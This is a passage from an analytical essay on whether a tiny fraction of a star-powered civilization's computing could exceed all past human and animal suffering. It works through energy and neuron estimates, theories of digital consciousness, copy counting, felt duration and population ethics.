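Most of the food never powered a nerve, because bacteria and fungi break down a great deal of plant matter and animals spend most of their energy on muscles, digestion and growth. If animals ate a tenth of what plants stored and their nerves used a tenth of that (both tenths are guesses), the Sun could supply the energy for every nervous system of the last 500 million years in about a minute. The fraction is still large if computing stays on Earth, where one percent of the sunlight would take 260,000 to 410,000 years to supply the same energy,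 a quarter or more of the million years that Newberry allows.

Past plant growth may have differed from today's, but this can't change the result much. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (2023) estimates that photosynthesis has fixed 10^11 to 10^12 billion tonnes of carbon since life began. At 40 kilojoules per gram, that is 3 to 29 hours of the Sun's output. The total includes the billions of years before animals existed, as well as the energy that plants used themselves.

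This check still assumes that a computer can produce as much suffering per joule as an animal's body did. Someone who doubts that computers can suffer might instead consider a civilization that uses starlight to keep ordinary animals. The Sun gives off as much light in 83 days as the Earth has received in 500 million years. If habitats surrounding the Sun supported as much animal life per unit of sunlight as the Earth does, their animals would suffer as much in 83 days as all animals in history have. The Solar System may not have enough soil and water for that many habitats, which would be equivalent to two billion Earths, but a hundredth as many would reach the same total in 23 years.

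### Counting operations

Counting operations instead of watts gives a wider range of answers because estimates of the computing needed for a neuron vary so much. The table divides several totals by the number of operations the Sun could power, first with the AI chips of early 2026, then at Robert Bradbury's figure for a star-powered computer, and then at the Landauer limit with a thousand erasures per operation.

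| What runs again | Operations | Chips of early 2026 (10^39 per second) | Bradbury (10^42 per second) | Near the limit (10^44 per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human history, 10^15 per second for each brain | 1.2 × 10^35 | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 microseconds | 1 nanosecond |
| Animal history, Cotra | 10^41 | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| Animal history, every neuron at the human price | 0.4 to 2.5 × 10^44 | 11 hours to 3 days | 40 seconds to 4 minutes | 0.4 to 2.5 seconds |
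| Animal history, Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 4 × 10^47 | 13 years | 5 days | 1 hour |
| Animal history, Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 4 × 10^51 | 127,000 years | 127 years | 1.3 years |

Bostrom's 2001 draft gives less than 10^-7 seconds for human history, close to the result in the first row because he also used Bradbury's figure. Even the slowest case in the table, 127,000 years, is less than 0.003% of the time the Sun has left. That case combines the neuron model that needs the most computation with a deliberately high neuron count and existing hardware.

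In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly compared the 10^85 operations available in the whole reachable universe with the number needed to simulate all the neural activity in the history of life on Earth. His estimate of that number comes from his article with Shulman. With the low end of its range corrected, the article implies between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 operations, or between 3 × 10^-44 and 4 × 10^-34 of Bostrom's total. If all the stars in the reachable universe powered chips no better than those of early 2026, the total would fall to 10^77 operations and the fractions would be a hundred million times larger, at most 4 × 10^-26.

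### Replaying evolution

Dawn Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, calculated how long a Dyson swarm would take to replay 500 million years of evolution neuron by neuron. The answer was about three weeks:

1. About 10^25 neurons are alive at any moment. Over 1.6 × 10^16 seconds, that makes roughly 10^41 neuron-seconds.
2. A Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, so one replay takes about 10^48 FLOPs.
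3. A swarm that captures all the Sun's light and uses a million times the Landauer minimum energy performs 10^42 FLOP/s.
4. The replay therefore takes about 10^6 seconds.

A million seconds is less than 12 days. The three-week figure seems to come from keeping the 1.6 in the first step, which gives 18.5 days.

The third step contains a more serious error. At room temperature, a swarm using a million times the Landauer minimum per operation could perform only 1.3 × 10^41 operations per second. Drescher also accepts Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that the swarm turns a third of the light into useful power, but leaves it out of the division. Including it lowers the rate to 4.5 × 10^40 and lengthens the replay to about 14 months.

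The first step has an error in the other direction, because its figure of 10^25 living neurons is at least ten times what Ray found. Using Ray's neuron-year totals cuts the 14 months to between 9 and 56 days, so the original three weeks is within the corrected range. The computation assumed per neuron may also be too high. Shulman and Bostrom, using the same roadmap for brain emulation, give 1.2 million FLOP/s for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which would shorten the replay to between one and seven days.

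Evolution depends a lot on chance, so anyone studying it by simulation would want many runs. Drescher estimates that a million replays would take 50,000 years and would contain as much animal life as 500 trillion years of the Earth's present biosphere. 50,000 years is only a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's remaining life. Drescher presents these numbers as the high end. A simulator who cared only about the values of intelligent species could simulate the other animals crudely, so most of them would have no experiences.

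The claim nearly fails if a simulation has to include molecules. Drescher estimates that this would take a billion times as much computing, so a single replay would last 30 million years, or 0.6 percent of the Sun's remaining life. At the corrected speed, it would last about 1.1 billion years, or more than a fifth of the Sun's remaining life, although Ray's lower neuron totals would reduce that share to between 0.5 and 3 percent.

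### If only extreme suffering counts

Some people care mainly or only about the worst suffering, such as torture or a slow and painful death. They would leave most past moments out of the total, which makes the amount to match much smaller. Suppose the total includes only the final illnesses of children who died young, about 540 million life-years, and all the time women have spent in labour, for which Fabiano and Clare's upper estimate is 659 million. Together these are 1.2 billion life-years, or 0.03% of the high count of human experience. With 1% of Earth's sunlight, minds that did nothing but suffer at that intensity could match it in seven and a half minutes instead of 16 days.

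The list omits famine, torture, burns and cancer, though not every hour of labour is agony. If the true amount of suffering is ten times larger, the time rises from seven and a half minutes to an hour and a quarter. If all 850 billion life-years of slavery count as extreme suffering, which is surely an overestimate, it rises to 3.7 days.

Dying probably accounts for much of animals' worst suffering. If animals spent 4 percent of their lives dying, like one that lives for a day and takes an hour to die, computers running on the Sun's full output would match that suffering in 84 seconds to 9 minutes. Computers running on 1 percent of Earth's sunlight would take 0.6 to 3.7 million years, so most of this range is still more than a million years. If animals spent only 0.1 percent of their lives dying, like a person who lives 70 years and takes a month to die, this second group of computers would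 take 15,000 to 94,000 years. That is 1.5 to 9 percent of their computing over a million years, which is possible but not a tiny share.

All this assumes that the new minds are in agony the whole time. If they spend the same share of their lives in agony as people in the past did, the smaller total makes no difference, and matching human history again takes 6 millionths of a second of the Sun's output. If their share is a million times smaller, it takes 6 seconds.

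So extreme suffering could become very rare in a civilization powered by a star and still exceed the historical amount. The Sun could run 1.9 × 10^25 minds. If 1.2 billion of them, or one in 16 million billion, were in agony for one year, their suffering would match that from the illnesses and labour counted above.

### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much the break-even fraction changes when each moves across its full range while the others stay fixed. The low end for human life-years comes from Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the funnel of human experience* (2018). Ray thought either neuron-year total might be off by a factor of ten, and the neuron-year range includes that error.

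| Input | Range | Change in f, in orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power source | 1% of Earth's sunlight to the Milky Way | 22 |
| Weight given to animals | none, to every animal equal to a human | 17 |
| Energy per operation | chips of early 2026 to one erasure at the Landauer limit | 8 |
| Operations per second for one mind | 10^13 to 10^21 | 8 |
| Time available | 1 million to 5 billion years | 4 |
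| Share of past life that counts as suffering | 0.03 percent to all of it | 3.5 |
| Neuron-years in the past | 10^31 to 7 × 10^33 | 3 |
| Human life-years in the past | 1.65 to 3.67 trillion | 0.3 |

Judging this claim doesn't require a better count of past humans, or even a much better count of fish. The table has no row for the intensity r because people disagree about whether it is above zero.

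Neither of the two largest effects comes from measurement error. One is the power source, which depends on what a civilization decides to build. Half of the 22 orders of magnitude it spans lie between the Earth and the Sun, so the claim about a star doesn't require travel to another star. The civilization doesn't have to capture all of the Sun's light either. With the 1% that Newberry assumes, matching animal history would take 2 to 15 days.

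How much animals count depends on a view about minds, but that view matters less than the 17 orders of magnitude make it seem. If every animal counts as much as a human, the past contains 5 × 10^29 life-years. If the Sun's output powered human-like minds at 20 watts each, they would match that total in 26,000 years, or 5 millionths of the Sun's remaining life. If simulated nematodes also count equally, and each runs on 10,000 FLOP/s at the brain's energy efficiency, the Sun could power enough of them to match the past in about 8 seconds.

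Suppose several pessimistic assumptions are right at once: a human-like mind takes 10^21 operations per second, chips never improve on those of early 2026, and the civilization lasts only a million years after it captures the Sun's light. Each mind then needs 300 megawatts. Matching human history would take a minute and a half of the Sun's output. Matching animal history, measured by neurons, would take between 1,000 and 6,300 years of it, or 0.1 to 0.6 percent of the million years. The fraction is still tiny for human history, but arguably not for animal history.

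The claim fails for a star if we also assume that every past animal counts as much as a human and that the new minds must be human-like. Matching past suffering would then take about 400 billion years, far longer than the Sun will last. If simulated worms count too, it would take about 1,400 years, even assuming that simulating a worm's neuron takes as much computing as simulating a human one.

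## Whether computation can suffer, and how copies, speed and intensity count

The fractions so far assume that r is 1. Nobody can measure whether a computer running the right program would suffer at all, let alone as intensely as people and animals have.

### The argument from gradual replacement

The best-known argument that the right computation is enough for experience comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines surgeons replacing the neurons of a man called Joe with silicon chips, one at a time, until his whole brain is silicon. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so Joe's behaviour never changes.

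If the silicon brain feels nothing, Joe's experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. It might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion would have ended a full mental life. Or it might have faded, so that halfway through Joe says he sees bright red while experiencing a tepid pink. Joe couldn't notice the change, because noticing would alter what his brain does, and the chips do exactly what the neurons did. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that the silicon brain very probably feels what the original felt. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) also presents gradual replacement as one way people might eventually leave their biological brains behind.

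The philosopher John Searle imagined a different result, in which the patient's experience shrinks while his body behaves as before. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees something red. The activity in his brain is the same as in someone who sees normally, so it is hard to see where his horror could occur.

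As another possibility, Bostrom (2006) suggests in *Quantity of experience* that the amount of experience might fall while its character stays the same, just as there is less pain in the world when one person has a certain headache than when two people have it. Joe would keep seeing bright red, with no change to notice, but the amount of that experience would shrink. Bostrom concludes that the argument from Joe's case fails to rule out that silicon brains feel nothing, but he doesn't conclude that they feel nothing.

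Even if the argument works, it is not enough to support the claim about future computing. Joe ends up with 86 billion chips, each in the place of a neuron. An ordinary computer simulating Joe instead keeps a list of neurons in memory, and its processors go through the list over and over. Someone could accept that Joe's silicon brain feels pain and still deny that this computer does.

### Biology and physical structure

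Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their biology, and that running a program isn't enough, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. On HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce makes the same point, and adds that calling carbon a mere "substrate" assumes without proof that its chemistry doesn't matter. No other element shares that chemistry, and experience might depend on it. Pearce also considers whether the unity of experience requires quantum effects that silicon computers lack, but accepts that none of this is decisive.

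The usual reply is that a simulation can really have some of the properties of what it simulates. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. People disagree about whether pain is more like addition or wetness, and these examples can't settle that.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to being alive. A brain helps keep the body alive by constantly predicting and regulating its state, and Seth thinks that feelings may originate in this work. He also doubts that anyone can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, as engineers separate software from hardware. If he is right, there may be no program to copy. A programmer could simulate the body and its metabolism too, but Seth would answer that simulating metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

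According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, not on what the system computes. An ordinary processor would score very low on this measure even while running a perfect simulation of a brain. Hardware with the physical connections of a brain could score high, so Joe's silicon brain might be conscious when the computer simulating him is not. Critics object that the theory would also make some large, simple grids of logic gates conscious although they do nothing intelligent, a consequence Tononi accepts.

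*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates the question of whether digital systems can be conscious from the question of whether computational organization determines consciousness, as computational functionalism holds. People often confuse the two, but someone could reject computational functionalism and still expect some digital systems to be conscious, provided that their hardware has the right architecture.

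If experience requires life, r is zero for every computer, and only the comparisons based on living tissue, such as animals kept in habitats around the Sun, would still apply. If experience requires a certain physical layout, r is zero for ordinary computers, but a civilization could build computers with that layout. Brains have a suitable layout and run on 20 watts, so the break-even fractions based on that figure would hold if engineers could build computers that were as efficient.

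### What experts and indicators suggested in 2025 and 2026

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters. Their median estimates were a 90 percent probability that computers capable of experience are possible in principle, 73 percent that someone will create them, and 50 percent that this will happen by 2050. The survey counted only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning.

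The main argument that computation can suffer was that brains seem special because of how they function, and a computer could reproduce those functions. Several participants rightly saw no evidence that experience requires biology, but there isn't much evidence that it doesn't, because every undisputed case of experience so far has been biological.

Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part in their survey. The median probability given for digital minds by 2040 was about 50 percent among researchers on digital minds and 15 percent among the seven professional forecasters. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), found that AI researchers and the US public both thought AI systems with subjective experience were as likely as not to exist by 2050.

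Other researchers have looked for signs of consciousness in existing systems. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Patrick Butlin and collaborators published an updated method that year for deriving indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checking AI systems against them. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to estimate the probability that a system is conscious. Their model has 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself or consists mainly of carbon compounds, and 13 "stances", each a view about which features are evidence of consciousness. Experts estimated how likely the language models of 2024 were to have each indicator, and the model used these estimates to update the probability of consciousness under each stance from a starting value of one in six.

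| System | Average probability | Range across stances | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.6 to 0.96 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.2 to 0.82 | 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 0.006 | at most 0.03 | 0.03 |

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the system were conscious, divided by how probable it would be if it weren't. (The paper gives 0.05 for ELIZA, but a fall in probability from one in six to 0.006 implies about 0.03.) Shiller and colleagues don't endorse the probabilities, because they depend heavily on the starting value. The ratio is more useful. For language models it is 0.43, which is rather weak evidence against consciousness and would lower a starting probability of 50 percent to about 30 percent. Shiller and colleagues also don't present the model as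 finished, since it leaves a 15 percent chance that humans aren't conscious.

The wide range for language models reflects the dispute between Chalmers and Searle. Language models got high probabilities under stances that emphasize thinking and personality, and low ones under stances that emphasize biology. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains the split by the level at which each theory locates consciousness. It also discusses a 2025 argument by McClelland that agnosticism is the only responsible position until better methods exist. Models have become far more capable since 2024, which should raise their scores on the indicators of thinking but doesn't make them more biological.

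A low probability that the chatbots of 2024 were conscious is weak evidence about what a star-powered civilization could build, since it could run detailed brain simulations or any other system that a better theory of consciousness pointed to. The survey's 90 percent is closer to the probability that matters here, but it is still an opinion, even after a generous adjustment for who took part.

### What a one percent credence does

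If someone gives only a 1 percent chance that a program can suffer, the expected suffering from each unit of computing is a hundredth of what it would be if they were certain. The share of future computing needed to match past suffering in expectation is then a hundred times larger, though in most cases still tiny. For human history and one year of the Sun's output, it rises from 2 × 10^-13 to 2 × 10^-11. For animal history weighted by neurons, it rises from at most 0.04 percent to at most 4 percent of one year's output, or from about 10^-13 to 10^-11 of the output over the Sun's remaining life.

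Among minds of the same kind, either all can suffer or none can, so running more of them doesn't average the uncertainty away. For someone with a 1 percent credence that they can suffer, there is a 99 percent chance that the computing produces no suffering and a 1 percent chance that it produces a hundred times the expected amount. Whether to act on the expected amount is a separate question about how to make decisions under uncertainty.

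If expected values decide everything, almost no degree of doubt about whether computation can suffer could make the possibility negligible. Over the Sun's remaining life, matching the suffering in human history takes 4 × 10^-23 of its output. With a credence of only one in 10^20 that computation can suffer, the share that matches it in expectation is still just 0.4 percent. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism, and it is a good reason to hesitate before relying on expected values. Some take it as evidence that they are a poor guide when probabilities are very small. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, recommends suspicion of any simple argument that one action matters 10^30 times as much as another. A 1 percent credence is far from that extreme, though, and people buy insurance against less likely events.

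Someone whose credence that computation can suffer is exactly zero can ignore the expected total, since zero times any number is zero. That is a very strong position, because no later evidence could change it by ordinary probabilistic reasoning. It makes most sense for someone who thinks that "this program is in pain" is a confusion, like saying that the number seven is in pain. For an agnostic of McClelland's kind, no credence is justified, so the expected total can't be calculated.

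A person's credence in digital suffering is also linked to their estimate of past suffering. In the Digital Consciousness Model, the stance based on similarity to known biological minds was among those most favourable to consciousness in chickens and least favourable to it in language models. Someone who holds that view should count a great deal of past animal suffering and expect little or none from computers. Someone who thinks very simple information processing is enough for experience should count the nematodes, but also expect simple programs to be able to suffer. The claim fails for a star in the case where every worm counts fully but only human-like digital minds count, and few people would hold both assumptions.

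### Whether identical copies count separately

K is the number of minds that can run at once, counting every running program as a separate mind. Software is easy to copy, so most of those minds might be exact duplicates. Bostrom uses "Duplication" for the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they share one.

Bostrom accepts Duplication mainly for ethical reasons. If identical experiences counted only once, as Unification holds, copying a brain in agony would do no harm, because the agony already exists. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state would probably occur somewhere whatever anyone did, so torture could never add any pain. He also argues that Unification would stop people from learning from measurements. In a large enough universe, somebody obtains every possible mistaken measurement, but people can still learn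 because accurate readings are much more common. Under Unification, each exact experience of a reading would occur only once, so the accurate ones would no longer be more common.

The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until each brain consists entirely of the other's original material. If you are one of those brains, you never cross the table at any particular moment, yet you finish on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that two separate streams of experience can exist throughout the operation, whoever they belong to.

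Whether a machine counts as one computer or two can depend on what would happen if something went wrong. Suppose an engineer doubles the thickness of every wire in a computer that runs a conscious program. More current flows, but Bostrom would still count one mind. Next, the engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation down the middle of every wire, memory cell and logic gate. No current was crossing the middle, so every signal continues as before, yet there are now two computers and, according to Duplication, two minds. Before the insulation went in, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would have flowed through the lower half, which the insulation now prevents.

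It is odd that pain could double when no signal has changed, but the alternatives seem worse. If the amount of pain depended on the amount of current, a computer with thicker wires would feel more pain. If neither the current nor the number of computers mattered, the engineer could move one of the two computers to another galaxy and leave it running, and its pain would still add nothing to the total.

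The choice affects the computing budget. Under Duplication, splitting a thick wire into two insulated thin ones, each with half the current, counts as an improvement in efficiency and raises K. If current or energy determined the amount of experience instead, efficient hardware would produce no more suffering per joule than wasteful hardware. The eight orders of magnitude in efficiency between the chips of early 2026 and the Landauer limit would make no difference to f, and it would be natural to measure every machine against the human brain's 20 watts.

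Whether a repeated computation adds suffering is also a question when one computer runs the same program twice, with no change to its wires. If the program is deterministic and receives the same inputs, the second run repeats every state of the first. If the program suffers, Duplication implies that the second run causes a second bout of pain, while Unification implies that it adds no more pain.

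Under Unification, an exact replay of human history would add no suffering, because all those experiences have already happened. That would defeat the simplest version of the claim, but designers could easily avoid the problem by making the minds slightly different. 84 bits would be enough to distinguish the experiences of all the Sun's 1.9 × 10^25 minds. That is less than a millionth of a second of sensory input at the 10^8 bits per second that Bostrom assumed in his simulation argument. The differences would have to affect what the minds feel, but copies of one trained mind would soon diverge if they lived in slightly different surroundings. A single training run could therefore produce all the copies, and they would still count separately.

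The fraction f would change much only on a stronger view, in which nearly identical experiences also count as nearly one. It would then depend on how varied the suffering was. If a million near-copies counted as one, f would be a million times larger, and using all of a star's computers to run variations on a single bad day might add little more suffering than that one day.

Bostrom also argues that the number of minds needn't be whole. If the insulation between the two halves of the wires leaked at random, or each logic gate gave the right output only 99 percent of the time, the machine might still, by luck, go through every state of the program correctly. Bostrom doubts that a full experience disappears at an exact level of unreliability, so he suggests that such a machine might support, say, 0.85 of a mind. Gates in ordinary computers almost never fail, so this would barely change the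 count for them. It might matter for hardware near the Landauer limit, where heat can easily disturb a bit, unless the designers spent energy on correcting errors.

### Fast minds and slow minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. They expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than people. They hold that how much such a mind gains from living should be measured in subjective time, so a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year gains a thousand years' worth of life.

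If that is right, a mind that runs a thousand times faster does suffer a thousand times more per second. It also needs a thousand times as many operations per second, so the same budget can run only a thousandth as many minds. The total suffering stays the same, and f doesn't change. (Shulman and Bostrom expect costs to rise faster than speed near the limits of technology, which would make extreme speeds a poor way to produce experience.)

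If suffering is instead measured by clock time, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human uses a thousand times the computing, but its pain counts for no more per second, so f becomes a thousand times larger. At a millionfold speed, matching human history within a year would take 2 × 10^-7 of the Sun's output instead of 2 × 10^-13. Matching animal history in a year would be impossible, but doing so over the Sun's remaining life would take only about 10^-8 to 10^-7 of its output. Running minds at a thousandth of human speed would make f a thousand times smaller, because each mind would need 0.02 watts instead of 20.

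In *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes the most thorough case against using felt time to measure suffering. He first distinguishes how long a pain feels from how long the sufferer believes it lasted. Someone in pain for six minutes who believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. So if felt duration matters, it has to be part of the experience itself. Mogensen then asks what it could consist of.

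One theory is that people's thoughts speed up during accidents, which makes the world seem slow by comparison. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, for example, said that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. Mogensen objects that a pain isn't worse merely because the thoughts that accompany it move faster. Faster thinking might make a pain more intense by changing how much attention it gets, but the pain would then be worse because of its intensity rather than how long it seemed to last.

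According to another theory, experience comes in frames, like a film, and time feels longer when more frames pass each second. Some evidence suggests that human vision works this way. People sometimes see a spinning wheel turn backwards even in steady light, as it can on film when each frame catches the wheel just short of a full turn. The theory could change estimates of past suffering as well as future suffering. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, while honeybees, dragonflies and flies can follow 200 to 350. If these limits reflected frame rates, and suffering were counted in frames, a year of an insect's pain would count up to six times as much. That factor is small compared with the other uncertainties about insects.

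Mogensen doubts that frames matter in themselves. A mind whose experience flowed continuously would have no frames to count, but its pain would still be bad. He can see a reason to care about frames if experience switches off between them. More frames would then make pain worse, but only because the pain would fill more clock time. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, closing all the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad. With frames of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 90, the limit is ten. For a fast digital mind to suffer a million times as much per second as a human, ordinary human experience would have to be switched off for all but a millionth of the time.

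Many people find a thought experiment more convincing than any theory of felt time. A computer simulates the complete life of a woman called Simone, once in under an hour and once over several decades. The computation is the same both times, and Simone can't tell the difference. It seems absurd that her slower life could contain vastly more suffering than her faster one. Mogensen replies that "can't tell the difference" only makes sense once we have decided which moments of the two lives to compare, and that matching them by felt time assumes the conclusion.

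Mogensen gives the example of a mind with almost no memory, in constant pain. It can't tell whether the pain lasts one second or two, since every moment is the same, but two seconds are surely worse. So two pains can be indistinguishable from the inside without being equally bad. But the example doesn't show that clock time is what matters, because on the same hardware two seconds of pain also take twice as much computation as one, while Simone's two lives take the same amount. Mogensen leaves open that neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that longer pains are usually worse because of some other property, which could be the same in both of Simone's lives.

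Measuring suffering by clock time gives odd results for slow computers. A digital computer doesn't change its stored state between steps. If someone pauses Simone's simulation for a year during a toothache, strict clock time might add a year of toothache, even though the pause uses almost no energy. A defender could say that a paused mind feels nothing, but a very slow simulation consists almost entirely of pauses. Mogensen notes that experience might instead hold its content from one update to the next, as a liquid crystal display does, in which case the pain would continue throughout the pause. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* still lists the choice between objective and subjective duration as an open question. Measuring by the amount of computation avoids these results and leaves f unchanged, and it seems the best working assumption. If it is wrong, the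 fraction could move by a factor of a thousand or a million in either direction, depending on how fast the minds run.

### How intense digital suffering could be

Evolution shaped the worst pain humans can feel, and there is no obvious reason why worse pain should be impossible. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure, second for second, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them as much. Designers not bound by evolution could give a mind pleasures as intense as the worst pain. More speculatively, they add, a mind could feel bliss or misery outside human experience.

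The evolutionary argument is stronger for greater pleasure than for greater pain. If natural selection already favored making injuries extremely painful, human pain might be near an upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom consider one possible limit, a feeling that takes up all of a mind's attention, but they think a larger mind could still contain more of that feeling. A larger mind also takes more computing, however, so if suffering grows only in proportion to the mind's size, f stays the same.

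The total therefore depends on how suffering grows with the computation a mind needs, and Shulman and Bostrom see no reason to expect suffering per unit of computation to peak at human size. A few giant minds would produce the most suffering if it grows faster than computation, and vast numbers of tiny minds would if it grows more slowly. For example, if a mind's experience is weighted by the square root of its number of neurons, a simulated nematode suffers about 17,000 times as much per neuron as a simulated human. On that measure, past experience totals about 3 × 10^25 human life-years. Computers powered by the Sun would take about 19 months to match that by running human-like minds, or about 50 minutes by running simulated nematodes at the same energy per neuron.

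In the formula, r covers only how strongly each mind suffers, while the number of minds belongs in K. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for confusing the two when they list rapid copying among the ways a digital mind could benefit more from resources than a human does. Rapid copying adds minds without making any one of them feel more, so counting it in both r and K would make the fraction much too small.

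No one knows how large r could be. Caviola and Saad asked their participants about digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, and most doubted that these would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. If suffering were a thousand times as intense, f would fall by a factor of a thousand. This would matter most for a civilization confined to Earth. Using 1% of Earth's sunlight, such a civilization could then match the suffering in animal history in 15,000 to 94,000 years instead of 15 to 94 million.

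Intensity could also be far below the human level. Even if computation is enough for consciousness, a conscious program might not suffer, because experiences needn't be pleasant or unpleasant. Digital minds also needn't get sick, go hungry or age, and Shulman and Bostrom think that designers could remove much of the pain that evolution built into people. Tomasik calculates how much future experience matters by multiplying sentience, intensity and duration. He includes another factor for how much more it matters to influence digital experience than biological experience, which depends partly on how intense the digital experience is. This factor might be well above 1 if future minds seek out intense feelings, but close to 1 if most experience belongs to low-level parts of programs whose feelings are fairly mild.

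If the minds that suffer do so at a millionth of the average historical intensity, f is a million times larger. Matching the suffering in human history within a year would still take only 2 × 10^-7 of the Sun's output. Matching the suffering in animal history would take 70 to 400 years of the Sun's entire output, or about 10^-8 to 10^-7 of its remaining life. If the intensity is zero, no fraction of computing would be enough to match either.

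Most computing might serve purposes that require no suffering, such as forecasting the weather or proving theorems. That would affect whether the share of computing that involves suffering ever reached f, but not f itself. Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed about the balance of good and bad in digital lives, but leaned slightly towards good. Those who expected bad lives mentioned neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Most thought little of a digital mind's welfare would occur before its release, but some suspected that training could involve intense suffering that outweighed everything the mind felt afterwards.

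## Whether a tiny share is still a catastrophe

Althaus and Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk give an example in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones, or one for every ten billion. At that ratio, the Earth today would have about one unhappy person, or none. Yet 10^25 is more than a million billion times today's human population. At 20 watts per mind, the happy beings would need about a fifth of the Milky Way's starlight, and the unhappy ones about half the Sun's output.

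Althaus and Gloor count this as an s-risk but not an existential risk, although they allow in a footnote that the future has lost a little of its potential, since the 10^25 could have been happy too. To call the event a catastrophe because it exceeds all past suffering, one needs four premises:

1. How bad suffering is depends on its amount, not on its share of all experience.
2. The suffering of different individuals adds up.
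3. Happiness elsewhere doesn't cancel it.
4. All the suffering in Earth's past is a fitting yardstick for a catastrophe.

### Amounts and shares

On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of individuals. Suppose a happy life counts as +1 and an unhappy one as −1. The event lowers the total by 10^25, just as it would in an otherwise empty universe, but it lowers the average by only two ten-billionths. Adding one unhappy person to a world of 8 billion happy people would lower that world's average slightly more. So on the average view, one unhappy person on a happy Earth is a greater loss than 10^25 of them in the larger future, which is very hard to believe.

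Another problem with the average view is that it makes creating happy people elsewhere a way of dealing with torture. Suppose torturers hold a thousand people on one planet, and a billion happy strangers come into existence on another, with no contact between the two. The average rises from agony to near bliss, but the thousand victims are in the same pain for just as long. The view also implies that adding victims would improve a world where everyone is in agony, if the new victims' agony were slightly milder, because the average would rise.

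The premise is only about how bad the suffering is. Whether good things elsewhere can make up for it is a separate question. A defender who says that the average measures how good the world is overall, and that the torture itself is as bad as ever, therefore accepts the premise.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) makes a similar point about aliens. If intelligent life from Earth died out, a flourishing civilization elsewhere in the universe wouldn't make that any less of a catastrophe. She is interested in the absolute loss of value, not the proportion lost "in some grand cosmic sense".

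Shares are still useful for some purposes. Residents can use a murder rate to judge how much danger they are in, and a government can use it to judge how well its police are doing. A civilization in which only one individual in ten billion is miserable probably treats its members well, but the low share doesn't reduce the number who are miserable.

People tend to judge by shares. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants thought a programme that would save 4,500 refugees' lives was more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that participants even preferred adding suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the population with the better total became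 stronger. This is some evidence that judging by shares is a mental shortcut, not a principle that people hold on reflection.

### Whether suffering adds up

In *The Problem of Pain*, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis denied that suffering adds up across people. If two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, one can say that the room contains twice the pain, but neither person suffers that much. Lewis thought that once one person suffers as much as a person can, a million fellow sufferers add no more pain. Christian apologists still use the argument to help reconcile the world's evil with a good God. Hall (2026), in *No One Suffers More than One Person's Pain*, quotes it alongside a modern version by Randy Alcorn.

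The philosopher John Taurek reached a similar view without the theology. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger or five others. In *Should the numbers count?* (1977), Taurek argued that the larger number gives the rescuer no reason to choose the five, and suggested flipping a coin. He pointed out that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine.

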